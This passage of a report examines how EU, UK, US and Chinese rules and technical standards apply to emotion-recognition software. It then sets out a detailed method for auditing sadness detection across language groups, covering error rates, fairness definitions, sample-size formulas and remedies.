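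The Commission notes that identifying whether somebody is sick is not emotion recognition, so a program that reports only depression could fall outside the category. If the program is a medical device that needs an outside assessment before sale, it will still be high-risk, and its maker has until August 2028 to comply.

If a maker sells the first unit of a model before December 2027, it can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements unless it significantly changes the design. Systems meant for public authorities lose this exemption in 2030. The exemption gives makers a reason not to fix faults. A company that significantly redesigns its software because it misses sadness in Korean speakers would have to meet requirements that a competitor could avoid by leaving the same fault in place. How much this matters will depend largely on whether authorities count retraining on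 new recordings as a significant change.

### What makers will have to test

The rules for high-risk systems come close to requiring separate results for different groups of people, but they do not specify which groups or which results. According to the law firm CMS, Article 10 of the Act requires training and test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. The data must also have statistical properties appropriate to the people the system is intended to be used on. Makers must look for and correct biases that could lead to illegal discrimination.

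A maker must then tell its customers how accurate the system is and by what metric. It must also report performance for specific groups of people "when appropriate", according to the official text on the European Commission's page *Article 13*. Annex IV of the Act sets out the technical documentation that a maker keeps for the authorities. This must include the degree of accuracy for the specific people or groups on whom the maker intends the system to be used, without the qualifier "when appropriate". Makers will have to file the customer instructions, but not the technical documentation, in a public EU database, except for systems used in policing and border control.

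A company could meet these requirements and still hide a serious problem with sadness. In an invented example, a company tests its software on 9,000 clips from speakers of one language and 1,000 from speakers of another, with five emotions in equal numbers. The software recognises 80% of the clips for every emotion in both languages, except for sad clips in the second language, where it recognises only 50%.

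| What the maker reports | First language | Second language | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy over all five emotions | 80% | 74% | 79.4% |
| Hit rate for sadness | 80% | 50% | 77% |

Overall accuracy is only 0.6 points lower than it would be without the problem. Accuracy reported by language shows a 6-point gap, which a maker could attribute to the choice of clips. Only the hit rate for sadness in each language shows the full 30-point gap. The Act requires neither that hit rate nor a false-sadness rate.

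It also doesn't require separate results for voice and face. The human raters of the CREMA-D clips did much better with picture and sound together than with sound alone. If a maker's software did the same, the maker could print the higher score in its instructions, and the software would perform less well than that for a customer who bought it for telephone calls.

The choice of reference label matters as much as the metric. The Act defines these systems by their purpose of inferring emotions, but a maker can measure accuracy against what annotators heard rather than what speakers felt. As in the earlier example of two countries, equal scores on that measure can hide a large gap in how many sad people the program finds. An inspector could notice this from the technical documentation, which must describe how the maker labelled its data, but a customer reading the instructions probably could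 not.

Technical standards could fill some of these gaps. Authorities presume that a maker complies with the matching part of the law if it follows a harmonised standard, which is a technical specification that the EU has officially adopted. The Commission ordered the standards in 2023, and the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one, on quality management, which concerns how a company organises its work, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated that month. The others are still in development, so makers do not yet have an agreed meaning for "sufficiently representative" or "when appropriate".

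The missing standards benefit users in one way, because they make outside assessments necessary. Makers of most stand-alone high-risk systems certify their own compliance. For emotion recognition, the Act requires an outside assessor unless the maker has fully applied harmonised standards or equivalent specifications from the Commission. If the standards are still incomplete in December 2027, every new emotion recognition system that falls under the rules will need an outside assessment. The 2026 amendments give these systems their own code, AIB 0203, which authorities will use to record which assessors are qualified to check them. How thorough the checks are will depend on whether the assessors ask about individual emotions.

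### Building on someone else's model

Many new products will use another company's general model. Whoever turns such a system into an emotion recognition product becomes its legal provider and must test and document it. Under the 2026 amendments, the original developer must hand over documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give technical access for testing. The developer can avoid these duties by clearly stating that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one.

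A developer that does so has some justification, since it cannot foresee every use. But a small company that ignores the statement would then have to find out for itself that the model labels most sad faces as neutral, which the developer may already know. A separate rule requires a company that supplies a model for a high-risk system to agree in writing on what information and access it will provide, so buyers who negotiate openly are in a better position.

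Under the amendments, the AI Office, a department of the Commission, has sole responsibility for supervising systems that a developer builds on its own general-purpose model, with some exceptions. It would usually oversee a chatbot company that added mood detection to its own voice assistant. National authorities oversee the maker of an ordinary call-centre program. Bodies that enforce anti-discrimination law can obtain a maker's documentation through these authorities. This may be the most practical way for someone who suspects that a system misreads her group to get the test results.

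### Collecting the data to check for bias

To check whether its system misses sadness more often in one ethnic group, a maker has to know which users belong to that group. EU data protection law treats ethnic origin and health as special categories of data, which companies generally may not process. Age, sex and language are not special categories, though a person's first language can reveal their ethnic origin.

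The 2026 amendments added Article 4a, which widens an existing exception. Until then, only the makers of high-risk systems could use special categories of data to find and correct bias. Now deployers, and the makers of other AI systems, may do so too if it is strictly necessary. The exception already applies, so makers can prepare for 2027. The conditions are strict:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
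- The company protects the data with measures such as replacing names with codes, and controls and records who has access.
- Nobody outside the company receives the data or gains access to it.
- The company deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or reached the end of the storage period.
- It records why it needed the data.

A maker can make a good case that it meets the condition about synthetic data, because artificial faces like those of Tae and colleagues cannot show how a group really expresses sadness. The ban on outside access is a bigger difficulty. It seems to prevent the maker from sending the data to an independent auditor, who would have to rely on results without names or group labels attached to individuals.

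The regulation states that Article 4a does not require deployers of high-risk systems, or anyone who makes or uses other systems, to look for bias. A call centre that suspects its software misreads Turkish-speaking customers can choose whether to investigate.

### Britain, the United States and China

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner, warned organisations in October 2022 against using emotion analysis. Deputy commissioner Stephen Bonner said the technologies "may not work yet, or indeed ever". The warning was based on existing data protection law and set no accuracy threshold.

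In the United States, the most relevant rules cover hiring. Since 2020, Illinois has required employers to notify applicants and get their consent before software analyses their video interviews. Since July 2023, New York City has enforced a law requiring employers who use automated tools for hiring or promotion to have those tools independently audited every year and to publish the results by sex and by race or ethnicity.

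The New York audit compares how often a tool selects people from each group. If the tool passes 40% of applicants from one group and 30% from another, the ratio is 0.75. Like the accent test by Derington and colleagues, this comparison needs no reference labels, but without them it cannot show errors. A tool that judged applicants' voices could misread sadness far more often in one group and still select equal shares of both if its other errors offset the difference.

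In December 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, proposed rules for chatbots that imitate human company. Providers would have to assess users' emotions and their dependence on the service, and step in when a user showed extreme emotions. A distressed person whose emotions the system missed would get no help, so the hit rate for sadness in each group of users becomes a safety matter. Regulators would also need to check false alarms, because a system that raised the alarm constantly could easily meet a requirement based on detection alone.

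### IEEE and ISO standards

In 2024 the engineering association IEEE published IEEE 7014, a standard on ethical considerations in "emulated empathy". It describes how developers should responsibly design and use systems that identify, measure, respond to or simulate emotions. It does not set a test procedure, so two companies could both follow it and still measure sadness in incompatible ways.

ISO/IEC 19795-10, also from 2024, sets out how to measure and report differences in the performance of biometric systems between demographic groups, but it covers recognising who somebody is, not how they feel. Testers compare how often a system fails to match two samples from the same person, and how often it wrongly matches samples from two people, in each group. The corresponding errors in emotion recognition are missing sadness in a voice and reporting sadness that isn't there, and the statistical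 problems, such as groups that are too small, are the same. The reference labels are less certain, however, because a tester can know for certain whether two photographs show the same woman, but has no equally certain way to know whether she was sad.

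## How to audit sadness recognition across user populations

The standards described above contain no test for sadness, and the AI Act leaves the choice of groups and error rates largely to the maker, so an auditor has to design the test. The usual method is disaggregated evaluation, which reports a system's errors separately for each user group instead of as one average. *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (2021) describes the choices involved in such an evaluation and the trade-offs between the reasons for each.

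Suppose a company runs call centres in Germany and Indonesia. Its software flags callers who sound sad, and an experienced agent takes over. The company wants to know whether the software works equally well for both groups.

### Uses, harms and groups

The auditor should start with what happens after the software flags someone, because the same error rate can be tolerable in one use and dangerous in another. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (*KAISEN*, 2026) used synthetic patient data to test methods for auditing medical risk software. To decide which error rate mattered most for each use, they asked who reads the score, when, what that person does about it, and what harm a missed case and a false alarm each cause. For software that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, they chose the share of cases missed at a fixed alarm rate, because each hour of delay lowers the patient's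 chance of survival.

In the call centre, a sad caller the software misses stays with an ordinary agent, who may be brisk with her. A caller it wrongly flags as sad gets sympathy she doesn't need and takes up an experienced agent's time. Missing sadness is worse for the caller, so the hit rate matters more. The false-sadness rate still matters, because agents will stop taking the flags seriously if flagged callers keep turning out not to be sad.

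In other uses, flagging sadness can do more harm than missing it. Hernandez, Lovejoy and colleagues, in *Guidelines for Assessing and Minimizing Risks of Emotion Recognition Applications*, list the loss of loans and jobs among the possible harms. If a lender treated sadness as a sign of unreliability, false flags would do the most damage. An advertiser that targets people when they are sad can harm them with correct flags, so a more accurate system would be worse. According to a research poster, *Towards Accounting for the Human in Emotion Recognition Technologies*, some people also find accurate inferences uncomfortable and see them as a threat to their agency. Accuracy tests can't settle whether such uses are acceptable.

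The auditor should then choose groups by language, accent and country. "Western" and "non-Western" are too broad. Scherer's "non-Western" average, for example, combined Taiwanese and Japanese listeners who scored very differently on the same recordings. The company's list might include native German speakers, people who speak German with a Turkish accent, and Indonesian speakers in Jakarta, with men and women and several age groups in each. Every extra group needs its own recordings, so a long list means either a large budget or less reliable results. The auditor should fix the list before seeing any results, because about one in 20 comparisons will look significant at the usual 5% level even if the groups don't differ.

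### Recordings and labels

The recordings should come from people like the actual users, over the channel they use, such as ordinary telephones for a call centre or webcams in ordinary rooms for video calls. Hume AI's *Use case guidelines* note that anger sounds different on a football field and on a customer service call, and the same is probably true of sadness. The auditor also has to recruit, instruct and record every group in the same way. Otherwise the comparison will have the same problem as the speech benchmarks, in which English came from podcasts and German from a studio.

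Real calls are the best material, but few callers are sad. Asking volunteers to relive a sad episode produces more sad recordings, but the expression is more deliberate. In *How to Explore Biases in Speech Emotion AI with Users?*, Borre, Wold and colleagues (2025) worked with 12 teenagers and 12 adults over 55, who tried to express four emotions in Danish and English while a speech system analysed their voices in real time. This is a good way to involve age groups that most corpora neglect. But if participants can see the system's output, they may learn to speak in ways that produce the intended label, which ordinary callers have no chance to do. A sensible compromise is to test mainly on real calls and report results for prompted recordings separately.

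Some sad callers will sob or sigh instead of speaking in a flat voice. In the Montréal experiment by Pell and colleagues, listeners identified emotions faster and more accurately from wordless sounds than from speech in their native language, taking 417 milliseconds on average instead of 765. The auditor should score crying and speech separately. Otherwise, if one group's recordings contained more sobbing, the system would seem to work better for that group.

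Immediately after each recording, and before seeing any result from the system, the caller should say in her own language how sad she felt. She should tell someone who will not pass the answer to her employer or the company. Annotators then judge the same recordings without seeing her answer. Half the annotators should come from the caller's own group and half from another. Scherer and colleagues called for this kind of design in 2001, with speakers and listeners from several countries. An audit adds the software's ratings of the same recordings.

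The two panels of annotators should resemble each other in age and sex. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* cites findings that older listeners recognise sadness in the voice less accurately and that women generally judge vocal emotion more accurately than men. A panel of young German women and a panel of older Indonesian men could therefore judge sadness differently for reasons unrelated to culture.

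The panels also need enough people. If 60% of a population would call a clip sad, a panel of five will reach a majority against sadness about 32% of the time, and a panel of 15 about 21% of the time. *Label Authority in Speech Emotion Recognition* (2026), which studied Italian recordings with five votes per clip, advises researchers to record which annotator gave which answer and to collect enough answers to measure the variation. As a further check, *Tears or Cheers?* (2026), a benchmark of emotional responses across languages, used two native speakers per language, who had not helped build it, to relabel a sample.

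Having several labels also helps to locate the cause of a gap. For example, the software might miss many Indonesian callers who report being sad. If Indonesian annotators hear the sadness and German annotators do not, the software has probably learned cues that suit German speakers, and Indonesian training data should help. If the Indonesian annotators miss it too, the callers probably gave few audible signs, and no voice software is likely to do much better. The auditor can check the telephone line by also recording some callers with a good microphone during the call. If the software detects sadness in the microphone recording but not in the telephone recording, the line is causing the misses.

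For video calls, the auditor should run every recording through the system three times, with sound only, picture only and both. A single combined score could hide a large gap between populations in one channel.

### What the error rates mean for users

The two confusion matrices from the nine-country study show how German and Indonesian students judged the same German actors. As an illustration, suppose they were instead one system's results for German and Indonesian callers, and that 100 of every 1,000 callers are sad.

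| Per 1,000 callers, 100 of them sad | German callers | Indonesian callers |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 80% | 58% |
| Average false-sadness rate | 7.5% | 17.5% |
| Sad callers flagged | 80 | 58 |
| Sad callers missed | 20 | 42 |
| Other callers flagged | 67.5 | 157.5 |
| Share of flags that are right | 54% | 27% |

The last row follows from the three rates that determine it:

share of flags that are right = h × s / (h × s + f × (1 − s))

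Here h is the hit rate, f the false-sadness rate and s the share of callers who are sad. About half of the callers flagged in Germany would be sad, compared with about a quarter in Indonesia. These shares are lower than the 73% and 45% given earlier because sadness is rarer among these callers. The system would also be twice as likely to miss sadness in a sad Indonesian caller as in a sad German one.

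The average false-sadness rate gives equal weight to neutral, angry, fearful and joyful callers, which is unrealistic. If all 900 callers who weren't sad were neutral, 69% of the German sadness flags and 37% of the Indonesian ones would be correct. If they were all angry, as they might be on a complaints line, the figures would be 69% and 48%. The auditor should therefore report a false-sadness rate for each of the other emotions, or weight the average by how often each emotion occurs in real calls.

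*Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) sets out formal definitions of fairness based on these quantities. Equalised odds requires equal hit rates and equal false-alarm rates in all groups. The system in the illustration fails this test, because its hit rates differ by 22 points and its false-alarm rates by 10. It also fails predictive parity, which requires flags to be right equally often in each group, because 54% of its flags are right for German callers and 27% for Indonesian callers. Demographic parity requires only that the system flag the same share of each group, and here it flags 14.8% of German callers and 21.6% of Indonesian callers. Someone who looked only at this last measure might conclude that Indonesian callers were getting more help, although the system misses sad Indonesian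 callers twice as often as sad German ones.

A system usually cannot satisfy all the definitions at once. Suppose the software had the German error rates in both countries, but 20% of Indonesian callers were sad and only 10% of German ones. It would satisfy equalised odds, but 73% of the Indonesian flags would be right and only 54% of the German ones. The auditor has to choose between the definitions based on the harm each error does, which is hard in practice. *Assessing the Fairness of AI Systems*, a study of 33 practitioners from ten teams at three technology companies, reports that choosing performance metrics was among the difficulties they faced.

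Pfohl and colleagues argue that equal performance is an unreliable measure of fairness, because even the best possible system will often perform differently across groups. Two of their cases fit sadness well. In label shift, sadness is more common in one group but sounds the same in both, so a system that ignores group membership has equal hit rates. In presentation shift, sadness is equally common but sounds different, so even the best possible system may have unequal hit rates, for instance because people in one group hide their sadness better. A gap in hit rates therefore shows that one group gets worse service, but it doesn't prove that the developer could have closed the gap.

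Relying on volunteers can also distort the result, because people who let a company record them while they are sad may be more expressive than people who refuse. If that difference is larger in Indonesia than in Germany, the audit will overstate the system's performance more in Indonesia. Pfohl and colleagues show that an evaluator cannot correct for this selection without making assumptions about how it works, so the auditor should at least report how many people in each group refused.

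### How many recordings an audit needs

Small audits miss real gaps. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, give a general formula for the number of recordings. For two groups of equal size and a comparison of hit rates, it becomes:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here n is the number of sad clips per group, and p₁ and p₂ are the hit rates the auditor wants to tell apart. The 1.96 comes from a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 comes from 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it exists.

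Scherer's 2003 table lists hit rates of 71% and 58% for sad voices in two groups. To detect that gap, an auditor needs 7.84 × (.2059 + .2436) / .0169, or about 209 sad clips per group. His hit rates for sad faces, 79% and 74%, are closer together, so detecting that gap takes about 1,124 clips per group. Halving a gap roughly quadruples the number of clips needed.

The formula assumes that the clips are independent, but ten clips from one speaker are not, because some speakers sound sadder than others whatever they say. Researchers therefore multiply the sample size by a design effect, which *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* gives as 1 + ρ(m − 1), where m is the number of clips per speaker and ρ is the correlation between clips from the same speaker. With ten clips per speaker and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 0.1 × 9 = 1.9.

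| Hit rates to tell apart | Independent sad clips per group | With ten clips per speaker | Speakers per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% and 58% | 66 | 125 | 13 |
| 71% and 58% | 209 | 397 | 40 |
| 79% and 74% | 1,124 | 2,136 | 214 |

Recording more speakers is better than recording each one for longer. If clips from the same person have a correlation of 0.1, ten of them are worth about five independent clips, a hundred are worth about nine, and no number of them is worth more than ten. The 0.1 is only an assumption, and a small pilot study would give a better estimate. In the educational studies, where the clusters are groups of students, most correlations lie between 0 and 0.2. At 0.2, the 209 clips would become 585.

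These numbers count only sad clips. If the auditor records calls at random and one in ten callers is sad, getting 209 sad clips per group takes about 2,090 calls. Deliberately collecting extra sad recordings is cheaper and does not distort the hit rate or the false-sadness rate, but it distorts the share of flags that are right, so the auditor has to calculate that share with the formula above and the real frequency of sadness. The false-sadness rate needs a separate sample of clips that are not sad, with about 168 per group to detect a difference between 7.5% and 17.5%.

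A test that finds no significant gap proves little unless the sample was large enough. With 50 independent sad clips per group and hit rates around 70%, an audit can reliably detect only gaps of about 26 points or more. Roy and colleagues observe that a clean audit may mean that there is no gap, that the group was too small, or that the auditor looked at the wrong thing, and the results look the same in all three cases. The auditor should state the smallest gap the test could have reliably detected.

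It is harder for a maker to show that its system is fair. Singh and colleagues suggest that internal auditors reverse the test, so that the maker has to prove the gap between groups is smaller than some tolerance. If the true hit rate is 80% in both groups, the maker needs about 1,000 independent sad clips per group to show that one group's rate is no more than 5 points below the other's.

Every rate should come with an interval that accounts for the link between clips from the same speaker. The standard technique is the bootstrap, in which a computer draws whole speakers at random from the sample, with repeats, and recalculates the hit rate each time. *How Much Prosody Does Your ASR Encoder Already Know* (2026) describes doing this 1,000 times and reporting the range that holds the middle 95% of the results. *Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems* (2024) warns that intervals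 come out too narrow if the analyst ignores this link. *Statistical Testing on ASR Performance via Blockwise Bootstrap* (2019) found that corrected intervals were 1.5 and 2 times as wide as uncorrected ones for two sets of conversational recordings. That test concerned transcription errors, but a similar widening here would correspond to a design effect of about 2.3 to 4, so 1.9 may be too low.

With 40 speakers and 397 clips, a hit rate of 58% would have an interval of roughly 51% to 65%.

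### Human accuracy as a benchmark

An auditor needs a human comparison to tell a bad system from a hard test. If a system has a hit rate of 55% for sadness, and people from the callers' own group recognise it in 57% of the same recordings, the recordings contain few audible signs of sadness. In Scherer's review, hit rates varied widely even among listeners from the speakers' own group, so the difficulty of the recordings can greatly affect the result. With a human benchmark, the auditor can also compare the software with its usual alternative, an agent who listens to the caller.

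An auditor who compares software with human listeners has to choose those listeners carefully. In the nine-country study, Scherer and colleagues treated the German students as the reference for the best possible recognition of German voices, yet British students did slightly better on sadness. In the Montréal experiment, hearing their native language helped the Chinese listeners but not the Arab ones. A gap between groups of listeners may reflect how familiar they are with the speakers, the labels or the task. If a company hires only German annotators to judge Indonesian callers, and both the annotators and the software reach 58%, the company could advertise "human-level" performance even though Indonesian listeners might have reached 75%.

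The human benchmark is also uncertain. In the experiment by Geng and colleagues, the Chinese listeners' 81% for sad Mandarin is based on only 72 judgments, so its margin of error is at least 9 points. To claim that the software matches people, an auditor needs as many speakers in the human test as in the software test, and a reasonable number of listeners.

The reference label can also bias a comparison between people and software. If a clip is labelled sad because most of the annotators called it sad, the annotators will agree with the label almost by definition. The comparison is fairer when both are scored against how the callers said they felt.

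Even a fair human benchmark does not excuse a system with a large gap. An agent who is unsure can ask the caller whether she is all right, while the software just passes her on. An agent's mistakes also affect only the calls he takes, whereas the software would make the same mistake with everyone who speaks in the same way. The auditor should report the human figures beside the system's but base the pass mark on the harm the errors do. If finding fewer than 70% of sad callers is unacceptable, it remains unacceptable even when foreign listeners find 60%.

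### Remedies and what they cost

The simplest remedy is to change the threshold. The software gives each caller a sadness score and flags everyone above a certain value, which the company could lower for Indonesian callers. In the synthetic tests by Roy and colleagues, separate thresholds narrowed the larger of the two error gaps between groups in all 48 runs, by 28.5 points on average.

Changing the threshold reduces one type of error but increases the other. In the illustration, the software separates sad callers from the rest much better in Germany than in Indonesia. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, a standard simplification, raising the Indonesian hit rate from 58% to 80% would raise the false-sadness rate from 17.5% to about 38%, and only 19% of the flags would be right. Lowering the false-sadness rate to the German 7.5% would reduce the hit rate to about 38%. The company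 could make the two groups equal only by making the system worse for German callers.

Group-specific calibration adjusts each group's scores so that 70% of callers who score .70 are sad. This makes the scores easier to interpret, but it does not reliably close gaps in hit rates. Roy and colleagues found that it narrowed the gap in only 19 of 48 runs. A gap can remain because the software may give few sad callers in one group a high score, and their scores can stay low even when correctly calibrated. Group-specific thresholds and calibration both require the company to know each caller's group. The language a caller picks in the phone menu is easy to use, but accent is harder to determine, and data protection law restricts the use of ethnic origin.

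If the software has learned the wrong cues, more training data addresses the cause. Geng and colleagues tried several refinements to the training method without using recordings in the new language, and these raised accuracy by at most 6 points for the German-trained model on Mandarin and 8 points for the Chinese-trained model on German. Training on labelled clips in the new language raised it by 32 and 36 points, though the gains on real callers would probably be smaller. The company would have to pay for new recordings and for annotators from the callers' group, then test on people whose voices were not in the training data.

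Software can also abstain when a voice is unclear or unlike its training data and leave the decision to a person. Hernandez and colleagues recommend that systems detect unfamiliar data and that a trained person review the predictions, but they warn that reviewers may simply accept them. Abstaining can make a result look better than it is. Suppose the software flags 58 of 100 sad Indonesian callers, misses 12 and abstains on 30. Its hit rate is 83% if the maker leaves out the abstentions and 58% if the maker counts them as misses. The auditor should report both rates, along with how often the software abstains in each group, because a system that mostly abstains for Indonesian callers doesn't serve them.

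If the gap comes from one channel, the company can stop using that channel. Dropping the picture would help if the software rated the same voice differently depending on the face. But it would also remove useful information about everyone else, including callers with a speech impairment, whose voices the software may be especially bad at judging. The auditor can see what each group would gain or lose by comparing the separate scores for voice, face and both.

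Hernandez and colleagues also suggest that the software report "perceived sadness" or "downturned mouth", for example, instead of "sad person". This change is more honest and easy to make, but the software would still miss the same number of sad callers.

The last remedy is not to use the software. The company would then miss the sad callers the software would have found, which in Indonesia is 58 of every 100. It could still reach some of these callers by training agents to notice distress or by letting every caller choose to speak to an experienced agent. It could also use the software only in Germany, but Indonesian customers would then get poorer service because their calls would not be screened at all.

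After any remedy, the auditor has to test again with new speakers, because a maker can tune its software to the first audit's recordings. Later updates and new kinds of callers can also reopen a gap. Automatic monitoring is difficult to set up. Roy and colleagues tested an alarm for growing gaps and found that its false alarms and missed changes depended mostly on which set of synthetic patients they had generated, not on the disease. A threshold that worked for one set failed for another. Repeating the full audit after each major update is more expensive but safer.

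### Whether an audit can validate a sadness detector at all

A more basic objection is that researchers don't agree on what sadness is or how to tell who is sad, so an error rate measured against any label seems more precise than it can be. A company can then advertise its product as audited, which makes a dubious tool look respectable. Hernandez and colleagues, most of whom worked at Microsoft, acknowledge that the truth about a person's emotions is hard to quantify.

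The objection is much stronger against audits that pass a system than against audits that fail one. If the software misses far more sad Indonesian callers than German ones, whether sadness is measured by the callers' own reports, Indonesian annotators' labels or German annotators' labels, it has a problem under any reasonable definition of sadness. If the gap appears by only one of these measures, the auditor should publish all the results and not average them. Singh and colleagues note that earlier audits have influenced companies to withdraw products.

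An auditor can also test a narrower claim, such as that the software flags callers whom people from their own group would describe as sounding sad. Annotators can judge this even if nobody can define sadness. A critic can reply that agents will still treat the flag as a fact about the caller's feelings. Hernandez and colleagues describe this problem, in which a careful account of matching patterns to labels becomes "reading inner feelings" by the time it reaches the public. The narrower claim therefore helps only if it appears on the agent's screen.

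Comparing groups is especially likely to make a poor system look acceptable, because a system that is equally bad for everyone passes. Qwen2.5-Omni, for example, had fairly even hit rates for sadness across languages, although its overall accuracy was not far above guessing. An audit therefore needs a minimum standard for every group as well as a limit on the gap between groups. Someone other than the maker should set both before the test, and the maker should agree in advance to publish the result if the system fails.

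An audit may also fail to reveal that its own assumptions are wrong. Roy and colleagues built a diagnostic to identify what caused a gap in their synthetic data. It was right in all 144 controlled cases, but when they gave it the wrong list of features to examine, it identified none of the 48 cases in which the model caused the gap, and gave no warning. An unsuitable reference label could mislead an auditor of sadness detection in the same way.

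The weight of the objection depends on how the flag is used. An agent who sees a flag can ask the caller how she is, and her answer corrects any mistake. When a lender or an insurer uses the flag to make a decision about someone who never learns of the flag, nothing corrects the mistake. In that case, an auditor without a trustworthy label for what the person felt should refuse to certify the system.
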